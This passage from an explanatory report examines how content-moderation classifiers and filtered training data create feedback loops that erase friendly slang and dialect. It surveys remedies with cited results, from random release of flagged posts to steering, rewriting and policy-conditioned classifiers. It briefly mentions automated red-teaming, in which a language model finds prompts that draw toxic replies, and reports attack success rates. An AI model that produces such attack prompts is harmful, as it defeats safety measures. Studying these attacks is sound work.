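A more serious weakness is that the algorithm protects only the categories somebody has thought to list. Birds, cats, deer and dogs had no minimum, so the algorithm acquired no pictures of them. A developer who doesn't know that the filter misclassifies friendly slang won't set a minimum for that slang.

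### When human writing is not outside data

The model in Hardt's calculation converges to whatever the fresh source contains. Suppose friendly slang makes up 10% of the comments people submit to the newspaper, and the filter reduces this to 8.6% of the published ones. If a developer uses the published comments as fresh text, the model converges to 8.6% slang, even if people wrote every comment. Adding more of these comments only makes it converge faster.

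The same problem affects any web collection filtered by the same classifier, or by another with the same bias. A developer who wants data from outside the loop therefore has to check how the text was selected as well as who wrote it.

Text written before the filter was introduced is not shaped by it, but predates any legitimate change in how people talk. A random sample of submitted comments, including blocked ones, is more current, but it helps only while people still write the slang that the filter blocks. Interview transcripts, such as those Deas and colleagues used to test filters on African American Language, record speech that no web filter has selected, but they are scarce and expensive to produce.

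### Releasing flagged posts at random

Outside text gives a language model more to learn from, but a moderation classifier also needs labels for the posts it blocks. A site can get these labels by letting a few of the blocked posts through.

Suppose a filter flags 50,000 posts in a month. The site picks 1,000 of them at random, publishes them and collects readers' reactions. Each post had a 2% chance of release, so the developer counts each label 50 times when retraining the classifier. If readers accept 200 of the 1,000 posts, the developer can estimate that the filter wrongly flagged 20%, or 10,000 posts. The standard error is

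√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000),

or about 1.3 percentage points, so the true number is very likely between 8,750 and 11,250.

However, readers see 800 posts that break the rules. Halving the standard error would require releasing 4,000 posts, about 3,200 of which would break the rules.

The site also learns little about rare kinds of posts if it releases all flagged posts at the same rate. If 500 of the flagged posts are friendly slang, the sample will include only about ten of them. The site could instead release 20% of the flagged slang and 1% of everything else, and give the labels weights of 5 and 100. This yields about 100 slang posts and 495 others, so the site learns more about slang from fewer releases.

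The site could also have reviewers label the original 1,000 posts without publishing them. The standard error is the same, and no reader sees the 800 bad posts. At half a minute per post, labeling takes a little over eight hours. For most sites, this is the better choice, as long as the reviewers don't see the classifier's score.

But reviewers may apply different standards from readers, and an unpublished sample can't show how other people would have replied. As a compromise, the site could publish only the 200 posts that the reviewers accept. Readers' reactions would then show whether the reviewers are too lenient but not whether they are too strict, which is a smaller version of the censored feedback problem.

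The statistics are standard, but no known study follows a moderation classifier that a site retrained on randomly released posts.

Sampling what a filter rejects is much safer when the filter works on training data, because the deleted documents don't go out to readers. A developer can have people label a random sample of these documents and use the labels to correct the filter. The developer can also put a random 2% of them back into the language model's training set. They should keep their normal weight, since counting each one 50 times to stand in for the rest would undo the filter. This would keep some text of the kinds that the filter otherwise removes completely, although very rare kinds could still be missing by chance.

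### Marking text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep all the text and label the parts that the classifier flags. Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They split 3.3 billion tokens of text into sentences and scored each one with a toxicity classifier. Before each sentence they placed one of two markers, depending on whether its score was above or below a threshold, and then trained a 124-million-parameter model on all the text. To generate text, they prompted the model with the marker for acceptable sentences.

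The model trained with markers produced output with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. It was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. Deleting documents with bad scores reduced toxicity too, but made the model worse at that task. The output of the model trained with markers was somewhat less varied, however, and the model remained open to attack, since another language model kept finding prompts that led to more toxic replies.

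The same classifier marked the training text and graded the output, so this test could not reveal the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier gives friendly slang the bad marker and the developer always generates text with the good marker, the model will rarely write slang, and the text it adds to the web will be nearly as one-sided as if the filter had deleted the slang. Marking mainly preserves the model's ability to understand such text.

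The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels text with its web address, so no classifier has to judge it. A model trained this way wrote significantly less toxic text than an ordinary model when both were prompted with the address of English Wikipedia. But a chatbot that always wrote like Wikipedia would still leave out most of the ways people talk in comment sections.

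### Keeping toxic text and controlling the model later

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text are worse at recognising toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text also makes a model easier to control afterwards. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts.

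The table shows average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts from Toxigen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Steering means shifting a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| prompt that asks for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
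| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment brought its toxicity below that of the model trained only on C4. The advantage was large for steering and very small for fine-tuning on example answers. With more than 10% 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4 model.

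Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts, so steering interferes less with everything else. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations identified toxic text more accurately for the model trained on 4chan data. Strong steering lowered the score to 2.6 but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

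Li and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, which gives high scores to some harmless text about minorities. The text they added really was toxic, so they didn't test the worry that filters also delete harmless text. The experiment is a good reason to keep some toxic text in a model's training data, but it doesn't show that such a model would handle friendly slang or a dialect better.

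Another approach lets the model read toxic text without learning to write it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) tested this by putting 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter back into the last part of a model's training. The model used the toxic words as context for predicting the words after them. In one version, training ignored the model's predictions of the toxic words, and in another it penalised the model for predicting them. Also penalising possibly toxic words made the model slightly worse, so the researchers limited the penalty to definite cases. The uncertain cases would probably often include friendly slang.

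Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters that do this for subjects such as medicine. The resulting models recognised the subject almost as well as unfiltered models did, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Removing tokens also made it easier to train models to refuse questions about the subject, while removing whole documents made it harder. The paper warns that toxicity is more difficult to filter this way, because the words in a toxic comment also occur in harmless text, whereas a model can recognise medical terms as unfamiliar.

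### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They then used a language model to put harmful web text into a safer context, which produced 100 billion tokens of new training text. They also turned harmful prompts into conversations in which the assistant refuses, and marked harmful passages with a tag. The share of attacks on the model that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

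The main result compares all the methods together with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting or the tags contributed. Rewriting also strengthens another part of the loop, because what counts as harmful is based on GPT-4's judgements and the next model learns from 100 billion tokens of machine-written text. If the classifier mistakes friendly slang for abuse, the rewritten version may keep the topic but lose the slang.

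### Relabelling and appeals

All these methods rely on a classifier whose standard may be wrong. The most direct way to correct the standard is to have people label a fresh sample at regular intervals without seeing the old scores.

Hardt's formula shows how much this can help. In the earlier example, raters gave the deployed score 90% of the weight, and it took 22 rounds of retraining to reduce the error to a tenth of its initial size. If half of the raters don't see the score, β falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and three rounds are enough. If no rater sees it, the developer needs only one round.

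Hiding the score doesn't help if the filter has already changed what raters think. To detect such a change, the newspaper can keep a fixed set of comments, including blocked ones, and have new raters label it every year. If 10% of raters object to the slang comments in the first year and 30% in the fifth, the raters' standard has changed. A change in how people write can't be the reason, because the comments are the same. To find out whether the filter is responsible, the newspaper could also have people who read other sites label the set.

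Appeals cost less than regular relabelling and help the people whose comments the filter blocked, but they come from a skewed sample. *Civil Society in the Loop* (Pustet, Steffen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in development for organisations that monitor conspiracy theories on Telegram. Users see the classifier's label next to each post and can correct it, and the developers use the corrections to retrain the classifier or revise a language model's instructions. The developers expect a similar skew, because users are more likely to respond when they disagree with a label than when they agree.

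The team is considering two solutions but has evaluated neither. Users could rate every post in a representative sample, which would take more of their time. Or the tool could assume agreement when a user sees a post and doesn't correct it. The second option could strengthen the loop. If users correct only one wrong label in ten, the tool would record the other nine as confirmed, much as if raters had deferred to the classifier.

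### Different classifiers for different communities

A mistake in a classifier matters less if other sites don't share it. In the earlier example of two sites with opposite standards, style B survived because one of them favoured it. However, small communities may not be able to afford their own classifiers.

In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) tested this on posts from 50 servers of Mastodon, a social network where each server has its own administrators and rules. They trained a separate classifier for each server with only 128 labelled posts, then let similar servers share model parameters but not labelled posts. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, giving the rarer class equal weight.

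| Task | Separate classifiers | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| posts that need a content warning | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Perspective API supplied the labels for harmful posts, so all 50 servers had the same standard. When the researchers flipped a quarter of these training labels at random to imitate inconsistent administrators, the average score of the separate classifiers fell by about 13%.

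Content warnings are a better test of differing standards, because the people who wrote the posts decided whether to add one. The classifiers did worst on this task, even with shared parameters. Sharing could also make the servers' standards more alike, which would defeat the purpose of having separate classifiers. Bin Zia and colleagues limit this risk by letting only similar servers share parameters, but they don't measure the risk for communities that disagree about what is harmful.

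### Policies that change without retraining

Communities could also share one classifier and each give it their own rules. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-billion-parameter language model that takes a policy and a post as input and classifies whether the post breaks the policy. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, the company that developed the model.

The training data contains the same posts with different labels under different policies. For example, one hate speech policy might ban only threats against a few groups, while another also bans subtle slights against many more. The model can't label posts correctly under both policies just by learning what hate speech usually looks like, so it has to use the text of the policy.

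CoPE's F1 score for hate speech was 91% on policies and posts kept out of its training, compared with 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Both scored 84% on an outside test of hate speech. For harassment, CoPE scored only 73%, but GPT-4o scored 30%.

If the newspaper finds that its filter blocks friendly slang, it can add an exception to the policy and apply it the same day, without collecting new labels for blocked comments. The newspaper's past moderation decisions don't feed back into the classifier, because it doesn't learn from them.

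But the exception works only if the model recognises friendly slang, which it learns from text that other filters may have screened. The training labels have a similar weakness. A tool based on GPT-4 labelled each post under two wordings of the same policy, and for most of the process people reviewed only the posts where the two labels differed. If GPT-4 misread some slang both times, reviewers may never have seen the mistake.

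Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the model only in English and did no systematic fairness audit. They also restricted it to policies clear enough for independent readers to agree on nearly every case. The method may therefore suit threats better than rough humour, where people disagree about what the rule should be. They plan to use appeals to improve the model but have not yet done so.

### Moderation as feedback control

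A thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating until it reaches a target. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a whole platform. Its controllers measure how harmful the posts are, how much people post, and how much engagement the posts get. For each post, a controller predicts the effects of doing nothing, warning the writer, making the post less visible, removing it, and banning the writer. It then picks the action predicted to bring the platform closest to its targets, with a penalty for disproportionate punishments.

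The researchers have tested this only in simulation, with 10,000 users, 100 time steps and ten runs. They measured the loss as the sum of squared relative deviations from the three targets. The best controller had a loss of 0.061, compared with 0.315 for the best strategy without such control, which punished worse posts more harshly. Both kept harm low, but the controller used milder actions and reduced users' activity less. When harmful posting surged temporarily, the controller's loss was 0.649 and the other strategy's was 1.241.

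This comparison favours the controllers, because they minimise roughly the same loss the researchers used to judge them. The simulation also assumes that each post's harm score is correct, and the controllers have access to the average effect of every action. If a classifier wrongly gives friendly slang a high harm score, a controller will suppress the slang efficiently and the platform will appear close to its targets.

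The simulation doesn't retrain a classifier either, so it tests how to manage people's reactions to moderation, not how to correct the classifier. In an appendix, Tessa and colleagues sketch a controller that isn't given the effects of its actions in advance and sometimes chooses an action partly to learn from the result. This resembles random release, but they have not implemented it. A platform could also add the error rate from a random sample of blocked posts to the controller's targets, which would steer it away from blocking harmless slang.

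### Remedies that conflict

Random release conflicts with the duty to remove illegal content. A site can't knowingly publish an illegal threat just to get a label for it, so it has to exclude such categories from release. Readers then can't label posts that the classifier wrongly puts in these categories, and only reviewers can find the mistakes.

Several other combinations work against each other:

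- Old text protects a model from recent filtering, but it also pulls the model away from changes in language that a community has chosen.
- Keeping all past training data slows the loss of variety, but it also delays the correction of old errors.
- Sharing parameters makes small communities' classifiers more accurate, but may make their standards more alike.
- Toxic training text can make a model easier to control, but if the developer publishes the untreated model, anybody can use it without the controls.

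The newspaper's best first step is probably to have people label a small random sample of blocked comments without seeing the filter's scores. This takes little work, exposes no readers to abuse, and would show whether the filter misjudges friendly slang. The newspaper needs to know this before it can add an exception to a policy or set a minimum share for slang in reference data.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
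|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data | model output to next model | proofs by Hardt, image experiments by Wei and colleagues | collecting it; fails if the same filter has screened it |
| Random release | blocked posts to missing labels | standard statistics, no known field test | publishes posts that break the rules |
| Review without publication | blocked posts to missing labels | standard statistics | reviewers' time; they may judge differently from readers |
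| Marking text | filter to what the next model knows | small models, Korbak and colleagues | output can stay as one-sided as after deletion |
| Keeping toxic text | filter to what the next model knows | models with a billion parameters, Li and colleagues | more toxic model before treatment |
| Rewriting harmful text | filter to training text | one test of a combined method, Maini and colleagues | more machine-written text |
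| Relabelling without scores | displayed score to raters | Hardt's formula | regular labelling; can't undo a change in raters' own views |
| Appeals and user corrections | blocked posts and wrong labels to retraining | workflow without an evaluation, Pustet and colleagues | skewed sample |
| Community classifiers | one standard to many sites | 50 Mastodon servers, Bin Zia and colleagues | low accuracy with few labels |
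| Written policies | past decisions to classifier | tests in English, Chakrabarti and colleagues | the model's own mistakes remain |
| Feedback control | moderation to people's behaviour | simulation only, Tessa and colleagues | takes harm scores as correct |
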